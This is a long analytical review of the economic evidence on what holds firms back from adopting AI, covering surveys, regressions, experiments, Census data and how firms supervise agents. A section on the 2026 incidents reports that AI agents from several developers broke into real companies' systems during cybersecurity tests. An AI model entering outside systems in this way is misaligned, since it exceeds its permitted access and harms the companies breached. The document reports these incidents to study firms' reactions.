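DSIT asked firms that already used AI what stopped them from using it more widely, and large firms reported nearly every obstacle more often than users overall. Ethical concerns were cited by 34% of large firms, compared with 24% of all users. The gaps were wider for cost (43% against 25%), data complexity (39% against 23%) and unclear regulation (39% against 26%). This fits the warning from Mohnen and colleagues that firms that do more run into more obstacles. Only about 115 large firms answered the question, so the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, and the ten-point gap on ethics could be much smaller.

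In the longer conversations, large firms tended to name data security as their main concern, while smaller firms tended to name the accuracy of the output. A more accurate model would address the smaller firms' concern better than the larger firms'. One large retailer, for example, wanted to make sure that its data and intellectual property stayed within the organisation, which depends mostly on contracts and access controls.

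Even the separate results for large firms are of little use for understanding the biggest, because all three surveys put every firm with more than 250 employees in one group. A manufacturer with 300 workers is in the same category as a bank with 100,000. DSIT interviewed only 26 large firms in finance and real estate combined.

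## Whether firms with more concerns adopt less

Managers can be wrong about what held their firm back, so economists also compare firms, or whole industries, to see whether the more worried ones use less AI. A simple comparison of sectors suggests they don't. In the ECB survey, firms in information technology and research were the most likely to use AI significantly, and Ferrando and colleagues found that firms in this sector also worried most. Concerns about data, privacy or ethics made up 26% of that sector's results and distrust of AI's output 23%, compared with 19% and 13% for all firms. Accommodation and transport companies, few of which use AI significantly, had the lowest rate of distrust among service sectors, at 9%.

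These figures leave out the technology firms that rely on AI most, because the ECB did not ask significant users why they held back. As with large firms, part of the gap could also arise because few technology firms (11%) said AI was not useful to them. But even with that reason excluded, data, privacy or ethics accounts for about 29% of answers from the technology sector and 22% of answers from all firms, and the gap in distrust is wider.

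Firms backed by venture capital are also among the most advanced users of AI, yet only 1% cited distrust of its results and 9% cited data, privacy or ethics. They more often cited a lack of skills (39%) or incompatible systems (31%). The survey reached few such firms, so these percentages are rough. Among age groups, firms less than five years old were the most likely to cite distrust (21%) and the least likely to cite ethics (12%).

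### Deterring and revealed barriers

*What Hampers Innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2012) addresses a similar puzzle in older surveys, where the firms that innovated most also reported the most obstacles. It distinguishes between deterring barriers, which discourage firms from innovating, and revealed barriers, which firms meet only after starting. For example, a software company that has connected an agent to its customer records has had to decide who may read the agent's logs, while a builder that has never considered an agent has no reason to think about it.

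Revealed barriers can hide deterring ones. Suppose there are 100 software firms and 100 builders, and every firm with a use for AI looks into it. Half of the firms that look into it become worried about privacy, and a quarter of the worried firms give up.

| | Software firms | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 100 | 100 |
| Have a use for AI and look into it | 80 | 16 |
| Become worried | 40 | 8 |
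| Give up because of the worry | 10 | 2 |
| Use AI | 70 | 14 |

The industry with more worried firms also uses AI more. In software, 40% of firms are worried and 70% use AI, compared with 8% and 14% in construction. Yet in both industries, worry prevented one in eight of the adoptions that would otherwise have happened.

Comparing firms within one industry doesn't solve the problem. Of the 40 worried software firms, 30 (75%) use AI. Of the 60 unworried ones, 40 (67%) use it, and the other 20 had no need for AI and so no reason to worry about it. The deterrent effect appears only when those 20 are left out, because then all of the unworried firms use AI, compared with 75% of the worried ones.

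D'Este and colleagues made this kind of correction in an official survey of British firms covering 2002 to 2004. They left out 3,126 firms that had neither innovated nor met any obstacle, assuming that these firms did not want to innovate. For the remaining 12,024, they counted how many of seven innovation activities each firm had done, such as in-house research, training or buying new equipment. They then calculated, for each type of obstacle, the share of firms that rated at least one as highly important. *Is money all?* (2013) builds on their distinction and attributes the puzzling link between innovation and obstacles to samples that include firms that don't want to innovate.

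| Type of obstacle | No activities | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 30.7% | 29.0% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Market | 19.0% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Knowledge | 12.1% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.2% |
| Regulation | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 18.5% |

The percentages fall from left to right before they rise, which suggests that obstacles had kept some firms from starting. If all the obstacles were revealed, the percentages would rise steadily. After adjusting for differences such as size, sector and region, D'Este and colleagues found a statistically clear fall only for cost and for market obstacles, such as dominant competitors or uncertain demand.

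Regulation is the closest of the four to today's legal worries about AI. It showed no clear deterrent effect, and the most active innovators rated it as more important than non-innovators did, so British firms seem to have run into regulation mainly after they started innovating. The evidence for deterrence is also weaker than it looks in the table. The sample kept non-innovators only if they had reported some obstacle, but kept innovators even if they had reported none, and this alone raises the percentages in the first column. D'Este and colleagues also could not correct for obstacles and innovation influencing each other.

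### The same industries in 15 countries

The most detailed test for AI comes from Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who compared 24 industries across 15 EU countries using Eurostat surveys from 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each of their 1,400 observations is one industry in one country in one year, such as Belgian telecommunications in 2024. They looked at AI use in general and at "extensive" adoption, meaning the use of at least three kinds of AI, such as text mining, image recognition and machine learning. In the average industry, extensive adoption rose from about 3% of firms in 2021 to about 15% in 2025.

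Cette and colleagues sorted Eurostat's eight reasons for not using AI into three groups:

- "personal concerns", which despite the name are the firm's worries about unclear legal consequences, data protection and ethics
- "mismatch", which covers lack of expertise, poor or missing data, incompatible systems, and AI not being useful to the firm
- cost, which is a single reason

They used principal component analysis to combine the reasons in each of the first two groups into an index, the weighted mix that captures as much of the reasons' variation as possible. The index of personal concerns captures 81% of the variation in its three reasons, and the mismatch index captures 67%.

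In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

$$A_{cit} = \alpha + \beta_P P_{cit} + \beta_M M_{cit} + \beta_C C_{cit} + \gamma X_{ci} + \phi_c + \phi_i + \phi_t + \varepsilon_{cit}$$

A is AI adoption in country c, industry i and year t. P, M and C are the measures of personal concerns, mismatch and cost. X is other influences, such as staff training, employment law and the age of the workforce, which Cette and colleagues measured before 2021 so that AI adoption could not have affected them. The three φ terms are fixed effects, which account for whatever stays the same for a country or an industry and whatever affects all of them in a given year. For example, software firms use more AI than builders in every country, and the industry term removes that difference. ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained.

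A negative β for personal concerns means that industries where concerns are unusually common for their country and sector also tend to have unusually low adoption. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a figure varies. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Obstacle | Any use, 2021–25 | Extensive use, 2021–25 | Extensive use, 2021–24 average | Extensive use, 2025 |
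|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal concerns | 0.011 | −0.014 | −0.160* | 0.072 |
| Mismatch | −0.126* | −0.122* | 0.028 | −0.271* |
| Cost | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.111* | 0.015 |

"Any use" is an index of how many firms use each of seven AI technologies, so it also reflects how much AI they use.

Over the whole period, only mismatch has a clear link with adoption. The share of extensive users averaged 7.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An industry one standard deviation higher on mismatch had about 1.3 points fewer extensive users, which is substantial relative to that average. Cette and colleagues describe this as the effect of a "unit reduction" in the share of firms perceiving mismatch, but the unit is a standard deviation, not a percentage point. The equivalent estimate for personal concerns is 0.15 points fewer extensive users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9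 points fewer to 0.6 points more. This rules out a large effect of these concerns but not a modest one.

When Cette and colleagues analyzed each reason in the same data without controlling for the others, their results were closer to the popular account. All three personal concerns were associated with less extensive use. A one-standard-deviation increase in legal uncertainty was associated with 1.2 points fewer extensive users and 1.6 points more firms using no AI. The links were somewhat weaker for ethics and data protection. But the reasons are closely correlated, and the link with personal concerns almost disappears once they control for mismatch.

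The better calculation depends on why the obstacles occur together. A firm with no AI experts is also likely to be unsure about AI law, because nobody there has studied it. If so, the lack of expertise is the real obstacle, and holding it constant is right. But a firm that refuses to let an AI system read its customer records may report that it lacks suitable data. Holding mismatch constant would then remove part of the effect of the privacy concern. We can't distinguish these cases from the survey, because it reports percentages for whole industries.

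On average over 2021 to 2024, industries with more personal concerns had less extensive use, while mismatch had no detectable link to use. In 2025, industries with more mismatch had less extensive use, and personal concerns had no detectable link to it. Each comparison covers only 350 country-industry pairs, but judging by the standard errors, the change is probably not due to chance.

Cette and colleagues think that legal, ethical and privacy issues held firms back while AI was new, and that a lack of skills, data and compatible systems became the main limit after more firms wanted to use it. The ECB survey roughly fits this. Concerns about data, privacy or ethics were most common in countries with middling AI use (21%) and less common where use was lowest (16%) or highest (18%). Incompatible systems mattered most where use was highest.

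However, more firms cited legal uncertainty and privacy even as the link between these concerns and adoption weakened, so a rising percentage of worried firms is poor evidence that worry is slowing adoption more than before. The change in 2025 could also come partly from the survey, because Eurostat added generative AI to its list of technologies that year. Some firms that had used only chatbots may previously have counted as non-users.

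General trust doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries either. Cette and colleagues added a measure of how much people in each country trust one another, adjusted for industry, and found no clear link with adoption. But firms in a country where people trust one another can still distrust AI.

### Reverse causation

Cette and colleagues warn that AI use may also affect the obstacles firms report. As AI spreads through an industry, for example, firms compete for the same few experts and more of them report a shortage. Privacy worries could spread in a similar way if firms that have not adopted AI hear about their competitors' data leaks. Industries that use a lot of AI would then also have many worried firms, which would make concerns look like less of a deterrent than they are. The estimate could therefore be near zero because the rise in concerns from AI use hides a real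 deterrent effect.

The definition of the obstacles has the opposite effect. Eurostat counts a firm under "legal uncertainty" only if the firm does not use AI. In an industry where 90% of firms use AI, at most 10% can report any obstacle, which creates a negative link with adoption even if the obstacle stopped nobody. But Eurostat asks non-users for their reasons only if they have considered AI, so an industry with more interest in AI will tend to have both more users and more non-users who can report a reason. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

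To reduce the risk of reverse causation, Cette and colleagues replaced each country's answers with the average answers from other countries. Adoption in Belgium can hardly have changed what firms in Spain and Finland see as obstacles, so reverse causation within Belgium can't fully explain any link that remains. The link did remain, at −0.158 for extensive use compared with −0.135 before. But this check combined all eight obstacles, so it can't show whether personal concerns hold firms back. An event that affected the same industry in every country, such as a new product for accountants, could also distort the result. Cette and colleagues say their methods probably reduce reverse causation without eliminating it, and that firm-level data would help.

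The combined estimate also depends a good deal on one small industry, coke and oil refining. Without it, the estimate shrinks from −0.135 to −0.095 but remains significant.

### Experiments with firms and workers

Researchers can avoid these problems by running a randomized trial. The ECB included one in its December 2025 survey, as Ferrando and colleagues report. The ECB first asked each firm to estimate what share of similar firms (those in the same country, sector and size class) had already invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, by 18 percentage points on average across the sample. Large firms were further off (25 points) than smaller ones (14 points).

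The ECB then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the actual figure from its June survey. A Belgian trading company with 50 or more employees, for example, would have learned that 89% of similar firms had invested, and a Spanish one that 13% had. Afterwards, all the firms said what share of their competitors they expected to invest in future and how much they planned to invest themselves. The informed firms' estimates for their competitors were 4.3 points higher than the other firms', and their own planned AI investment rate was nearly 2 points higher. That is a large response to one number, since firms in the survey planned on average to put 9% of their investment into AI.

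Nobody had told these firms anything about safety. Some probably feared falling behind their competitors. Others may have worried less because they took their competitors' investment as a sign that AI was safe enough. The ECB could check this in its own data, because the same survey recorded firms' reasons for holding back. If firms that distrusted AI responded to the information as much as firms that lacked skills, distrust was probably a weak obstacle for them. Experiments with German and Italian firms also raised adoption plans by correcting beliefs about competitors.

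Concerns about AI can also reduce its use inside a firm that has already adopted it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorize images. They made a first choice, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide which 30% of them to invite back at double the pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only how accurate they were. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI, and the workers knew this.

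Workers whose use of AI was visible to an evaluator followed its recommendations less, switching to them in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The instructions said the evaluator would judge only how accurate workers were likely to be in another session of the same task, so following good advice should have helped them. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong records made no difference. Almog's further tests suggest that they feared looking unsure of their judgement. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

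The workers in this experiment were not worried about safety, but the result matters for firms that are. A company that logs every use of AI to catch errors or leaks also makes its employees' reliance on AI visible. Employees may then use the system less than the company expected, and managers are unlikely to mention the reason in a survey. The effect may be larger or smaller for permanent staff, whose managers know them, and for tasks where everybody uses AI.

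Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb came closer to testing the popular account in an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers, run before ChatGPT appeared. Managers who were shown information about proposed AI regulations attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training staff and buying AI software. This is some evidence that raising concerns can slow adoption and shift some spending towards addressing them. But regulation also brings compliance costs, so the managers may have been trying to avoid those rather than responding to concerns about safety or trust.

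### What a decisive experiment would vary

The European panel measures what firms did, but it can't isolate the cause. The experiments with firms and managers can, but they measure only plans, and a manager who plans to invest more after reading one figure may not do so. The ECB could check its result by asking the same firms a year later whether they had invested. Even then, the result would be about competition, because the trial did not vary how risky AI seemed.

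A better experiment would change firms' worries directly and then record deployment. A vendor of customer-service agents could randomly vary what it offers to firms that have a use for one. Some firms would get the ordinary contract. Others would also get independent test results showing how often the agent gives wrong answers or exceeds its instructions. A third group would get a promise that the vendor pays for the agent's mistakes, and a fourth would get a more reliable agent at the same price. Comparing deployment across the groups would show whether firms were waiting for information, protection against liability or a better product, and which of these a worried firm might pay for.

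The researchers would then need to follow every firm for a year or more, including those that turned down the offer. They would record when the agent went into production, which tasks it could do alone and how many of its answers staff checked, since a firm might respond to better test results by checking fewer answers rather than deploying the agent sooner.

If 30% of firms normally deployed the agent within a year and the test results raised this to 35%, the experiment would need about 1,400 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ECB surveys enough firms to compare two or three such groups, but it can't give them agents. A large software vendor could, and it already has records of when its customers start using a product.

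## Planned and actual AI use, before and after the 2026 security incidents

Without such an experiment, the best way to approximate the delay is to compare what firms planned with what they then did. In the United States, the Census Bureau has asked firms since 2023 whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. A second comparison is possible because AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, which gave firms a new reason to worry. Surveys and spending records from before and after may show whether firms changed their plans or use of AI. Both comparisons depend on measuring AI use consistently, but estimates for the same country at the same time can differ by 60 percentage points.

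### Why estimates of AI use differ

In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. From a survey of senior executives, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

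These figures measure different things. For example, nine shops might have 10 workers each and one company 210. If only the company uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 35% of workers use it, and 70% of workers work at a firm that uses it.

Allen thinks that differences of this kind explain most of the variation. But Census Bureau data suggest that weighting alone explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees, the share using AI rose only to 32%. Allen suggests other causes. The Census Bureau designed its original question to pick up substantial use, and firms may still understand it that way. About one in ten respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives, by contrast, may feel pressure to report that their firms use it.

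A firm can also count as an AI user while using very little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the ECB survey, 70% of euro-area firms used AI, but only 7% of all firms reported significant use.

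Payment records do not depend on what managers know or are willing to admit. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's data were adopters (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half "of all businesses", but Ramp's index covers only the roughly 85,000 businesses in its data. The same article explains that the index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

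The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work.

| Estimate | What was counted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms, each counting equally (Census Bureau) | End of 2025 |
| 32% | US firms, weighted by employees (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 |
| 41% | US workers using generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 |
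| 78% | US workers at firms that use AI (Allen) | November 2025 |
| 70%, of which 7 points significant use | Euro-area firms, weighted by employees (ECB) | December 2025 |
| 55% | US workers using AI for at least one of 11 tasks (U.S. Census Bureau) | March 2026 |
| Nearly 90% | McKinsey's respondents, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich) | May–June 2026 |
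| 55.9% | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 |

### The Census Bureau's changes of wording

The Census figures are the best for following change over time because the Bureau asks the same question every two weeks, though it has changed that question twice. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*), then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau widened its question from production to all business functions.

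Allen reports that the jump was 10.6 points in professional services, where use had been about 23%, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, where it had been about 5%. So the new wording raised the measured rate by about half in professional services and more than doubled it in manufacturing. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service, but a factory that uses AI for its accounts is not using it to produce goods.

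The Census Bureau lost its two-year trend when it changed its survey question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes an unnamed Census economist who opposed the change for that reason. Ramp thought the old question missed too much office work.

The old series had also given the misleading impression that large firms were retreating from AI. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart showing AI use at firms with 250 or more employees slipping from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, AI use in the same group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

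The second change came on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to start asking whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this was formerly called AI. The new name seems to have confused few people. In the last survey with the old name, 24.6% of firms reported use, compared with 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

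### Plans compared with outcomes

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels), published by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis in July 2026, is the most direct comparison of plans and outcomes. It compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did use it six months later.

In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. AI use then briefly grew faster than expected, before expected and actual growth converged. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

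The 2023 shortfall was large relative to planned growth but amounted to only a few firms in every thousand. Planned growth of a quarter would have raised AI use from 3.7% to about 4.6% of firms, but actual growth of 14% raised it to about 4.2%. If use had kept growing at the slower pace, it would have reached the planned level only about four months late.

Highfill and Samuels don't appear to have studied why firms fell short, since neither the paper's abstract nor the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, mentions it. The second half of the paper covers firms' motives for adopting AI in 2016 to 2018, such as automating work or improving quality, and whether the productivity figures later changed to match. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms fell short because they were still learning to judge what they could use AI for. This is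 plausible, since ChatGPT was less than a year old in the third quarter of 2023, but worries about security would have produced the same gap.

The comparison also misses delays that firms plan. A bank that has decided to wait two years for safer agents will say it doesn't expect to use AI within six months. Its plan will match its outcome, so its caution won't show up as a shortfall. The comparison detects only delays the firm didn't expect, such as a security review that took longer than planned.

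National totals can hide cancelled AI plans when other firms adopt AI without having planned to. Suppose that 20 firms in 100 plan to use AI and five of them drop the idea over security, while six firms with no plans start using it. Actual use is then 21%, as in 2026, and the total doesn't show the five cancellations. The Census Bureau could find such cancellations because it surveys each firm every 12 weeks for about a year, so a firm that states a plan answers again 24 weeks later. Matching those answers would measure delay far better than the national totals do.

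The industry results don't suggest caution either. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average but varied a great deal by industry. Financial firms, which must answer to regulators and protect customers' money, and professional services firms both used more AI by the second quarter of 2026 than they had expected six months earlier.

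More recent Census figures show a similar result for the whole country. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. By early October, 24.6% were using it. Use had therefore risen above the highest level firms expected in the spring, and it did so during the months with the most alarming news about AI agents so far.

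### The incidents and the VentureBeat survey

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by the evaluator METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems because a configuration error had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

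A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat seems to show firms reacting to the incidents. It asked whether organisations let AI agents make some changes to their live software based on automated tests, with no human approval. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations that deploy agents said they already allowed this or were building systems to allow it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that this fell to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

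The 19-point drop from July to August is unlikely to be due to chance. August's survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of their organisations did not deploy agents, so the 56% describes about 118 people. July's survey was probably of similar size, since June's had 157 respondents. With 118 people in each month, two random samples from an unchanged population would differ by 19 points or more only about once in 500 tries. The drop would be within the usual range of chance only if July's survey had fewer than about 30 respondents whose organisations deployed agents.

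But VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of its readers and panel members each month, so the more important question is whether the two groups were alike. In August, 53% of respondents made the final decision on buying AI, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the drop was even larger among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. They were also more permissive than other respondents in both months, so their larger share in August should have raised the overall figure.

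Other answers suggest that VentureBeat reached different kinds of company in the two months. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%, probably because August's respondents included more OpenAI customers. It is hard to believe that use of one supplier's tools nearly doubled among large organisations in a month. Those customers could also have had different rules about human approval. Plumb instead treats the rise as a sign that firms were buying more automated tests while trusting them less.

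July may also have been an unusual month. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated tests of agents in June. That share nearly tripled in July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Such a sharp rise, followed by a slump the next month, looks more like the result of surveying different people than of respondents changing their minds.

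The June survey found that 66% allowed unapproved changes or were working towards them, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of organisations with agents. If it covers all respondents, the matching August figure is 47%, and the fall is too large to be chance. If it covers only organisations with agents, the August figure is 56%, and the 10-point difference could easily be chance. VentureBeat did not infer any month-to-month trend from the June results.

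The July and August respondents could have been reacting to the first incidents but not to the later ones. Some in July may already have known about the Hugging Face attack, but all of them answered before Anthropic published its September report and before Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called for slower AI development on 12 September. Plumb notes that the data do not show why respondents became more cautious.

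In one July result, however, organisations whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed a customer were the most likely to be removing human approval. They may have concluded that the solution was better tests. Or the causation may run the other way, since companies that give their agents more freedom will see more failures. In either case, their own failures had not made these organisations less willing to let agents act alone, so it would be a little surprising if news of an incident at another company did.

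### Use and spending in the autumn

The Census figures show no decline in AI use. According to Kent Applied's table, 21.7% of firms used AI in late June, 21.8% in late July, 23.2% in late August and 24.6% in early October. The share grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month from mid-November 2025 to late June, and by about 0.9 points a month from then until early October. With around 20,000 responses per survey, sampling error could account for much of the difference in pace, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a substantial slowdown.

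AI use also grew at large firms, which are the most likely to have agents and security teams. In early May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. Willison's figure of 40.7% is an average of the six surveys from mid-July to early October, all within the period of the incidents. The May figure could be off by four or five points because it comes from a single survey, with only about 440 responses from firms of this size. The increase since February, which compares two six-survey averages, is much larger than that margin.

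Spending data are harder to interpret. Growth in AI spending by Ramp's customers fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article. The summary attributes the slowdown to OpenAI and Anthropic roughly halving some of their prices while customers went on using more, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents frightened buyers. If every price had halved, flat spending would mean twice as much use. In October, spending grew by 1.65% to a new peak, though "headwinds persist" (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

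A few customers can also change total spending. In July, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, more than 600 times as much as the typical firm, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical firm therefore spent about $12 per employee or less. If a few software companies ran fewer coding agents in August, total spending could fall even if almost every other firm spent more.

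Suppliers' revenue is weak evidence of whether businesses changed their AI plans after the incidents. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and said that more than half came from business customers (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). But many business contracts run for a year or more, so customers who signed before July would have kept paying even if they regretted it.

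The most relevant spending data on agents is how AI use varies over the week, because if companies had many agents working unsupervised, those agents would run at weekends too. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' AI use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at the weekend, as their other card spending does, and that the weekend share has not been growing. These findings date from the end of November, so they could be the result of firms restricting their agents over the summer. The simpler explanation is that few firms had let agents run unsupervised in the first place. The measure is imperfect because agents that only respond to customers' messages are also used less at weekends, even if they work unsupervised.

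### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

AI use might have grown even faster without the incidents. To estimate that, economists would need firms or suppliers that the news did not affect, and there are few. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents within about three months, so a company that wanted to avoid the suppliers involved had few large American ones left. The price cuts came at nearly the same time and pushed use up, which could hide a slowdown caused by the incidents.

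The Census Bureau's survey design partly gets around this problem. Because each survey goes to a different sixth of the sample, the firms surveyed just before a disclosure should closely resemble those surveyed just after. Firms would probably change their stated plans before their actual use, because removing a system takes longer than lowering expectations. Comparing expected use in the fortnights around 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed its first incident, would therefore come closer to isolating the effect of the news than comparing spring with autumn. It would still miss any decisions that took firms months to make.

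The Census and VentureBeat results can also both be right, because they measure different things. A company that gave up its plan to let agents change its software without approval would have counted towards VentureBeat's August drop. If it kept the agents but had an engineer approve each change, it would still be an AI user in the Census figures, and its AI bill might not have changed.

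## Human review and narrower use in place of delay

Most British firms that use AI already have people check its work. In DSIT's survey of 700 firms using AI, 67% said they applied a significant amount of human input or checking to AI outputs, 17% said some and 10% said a little. Only 2% said none.

Firms may have people review AI output without being worried about it. A person who asks a chatbot for a blog post will normally read it before publishing, as they would a colleague's draft. But DSIT also lists rigorous human oversight among the steps firms took to overcome barriers to adoption, along with training staff and looking for grants. The retailer that asked whether AI might be biased in hiring, for example, expected there would "always be a human element". Human oversight may be part of why most firms in DSIT's longer conversations said their concerns had not delayed deployment.

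The checks are mostly informal. Usually the person who used the AI also checked the result, and only a few firms had a set procedure, generally a checklist. Some firms that rarely used AI, or used it only for simple tasks, didn't check at all. These findings don't show how many mistakes the checks catch.

### Agents that stop after a few steps

A draft email is easy to check before anyone sends it, but an agent acts on its own, so a firm has to decide beforehand when the agent must stop and ask. *Measuring Agents in Production* gathered data on 86 agents in production or pilots between April and November 2025. Among the 60 whose developers reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% took at most about ten and 47% took fewer than five.

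Developers also narrowed what the agents could do. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports, but it can't change the live system, so an engineer has to act on what it finds. Other teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system, and run fixed checks before the changes reach the real one. An agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. Developers on 16 of the 20 teams interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks in this way. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started with employees because mistakes there were less serious and experts were on hand to spot them.

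When practitioners ranked their priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scalability. Another 17% put compliance first, and 3% put governance first. In interviews, teams said they put correct answers ahead of security, and expected the same restrictions on their agents to provide both. For example, an agent that can only read a database can't delete it, either by mistake or because of an attack.

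Fear of errors doesn't explain all of these limits. Teams also kept runs short because long ones were slow. The researchers studied only agents that had reached at least a pilot, which they found largely through their own contacts and through events for people who build agents. The study is therefore good evidence of how firms manage unreliable agents, but it can't show how many firms gave up because of unreliability, since those firms would not be in the data.

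More recently, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably because few people want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

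Anthropic can't see checks that happen later in a customer's process, so 73% may be too low. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and agents that take many small steps are counted many times, so the figure is weak evidence of what a typical bank or retailer does.

Supervision also changes with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If a company deploys an agent on condition that somebody approves every action, employees may start skipping approvals within months, even if no manager has decided to relax the rule.

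### When waiting is worth it

Take a system that would save a firm $100,000 a month for 24 months. There is a 10% chance that it is unsound, in which case it saves nothing and does $5 million of harm in its first three months, after which the firm withdraws it. The firm has three options:

- It can deploy at once without review. The expected value is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.1 × 5, or $1.66 million.
- It can wait three months for a $50,000 test that reveals whether the system is sound. There is then no harm, but only 21 months of savings are left. The expected value is 0.9 × 2.1 − 0.05, or $1.84 million.
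- It can deploy at once with three months of human review, which costs $90,000 and prevents 90% of the harm. The expected value is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.09, or $2.02 million.

The firm is right to worry, since going ahead with no precautions is the worst choice. Waiting avoids an expected $500,000 of harm but costs $320,000 in testing and lost savings. Human review is better than waiting because it avoids $450,000 of that harm and costs only $90,000.

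Whether review is better than waiting depends on the size of the potential harm and how much of it reviewers prevent. If the harm is H million dollars and reviewers prevent a share q of it, review is worth 2.07 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × H. Waiting is worth 1.84 regardless of the harm, so it is better when the harm reviewers fail to prevent, (1 − q) × H, exceeds $2.3 million. If reviewers prevent 90% of the harm, waiting is better only when the total harm exceeds $23 million.

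| Harm if unsound | No review | Wait for the test | Review prevents 90% | Review prevents 50% | Review prevents 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 1.96 | 1.84 | 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
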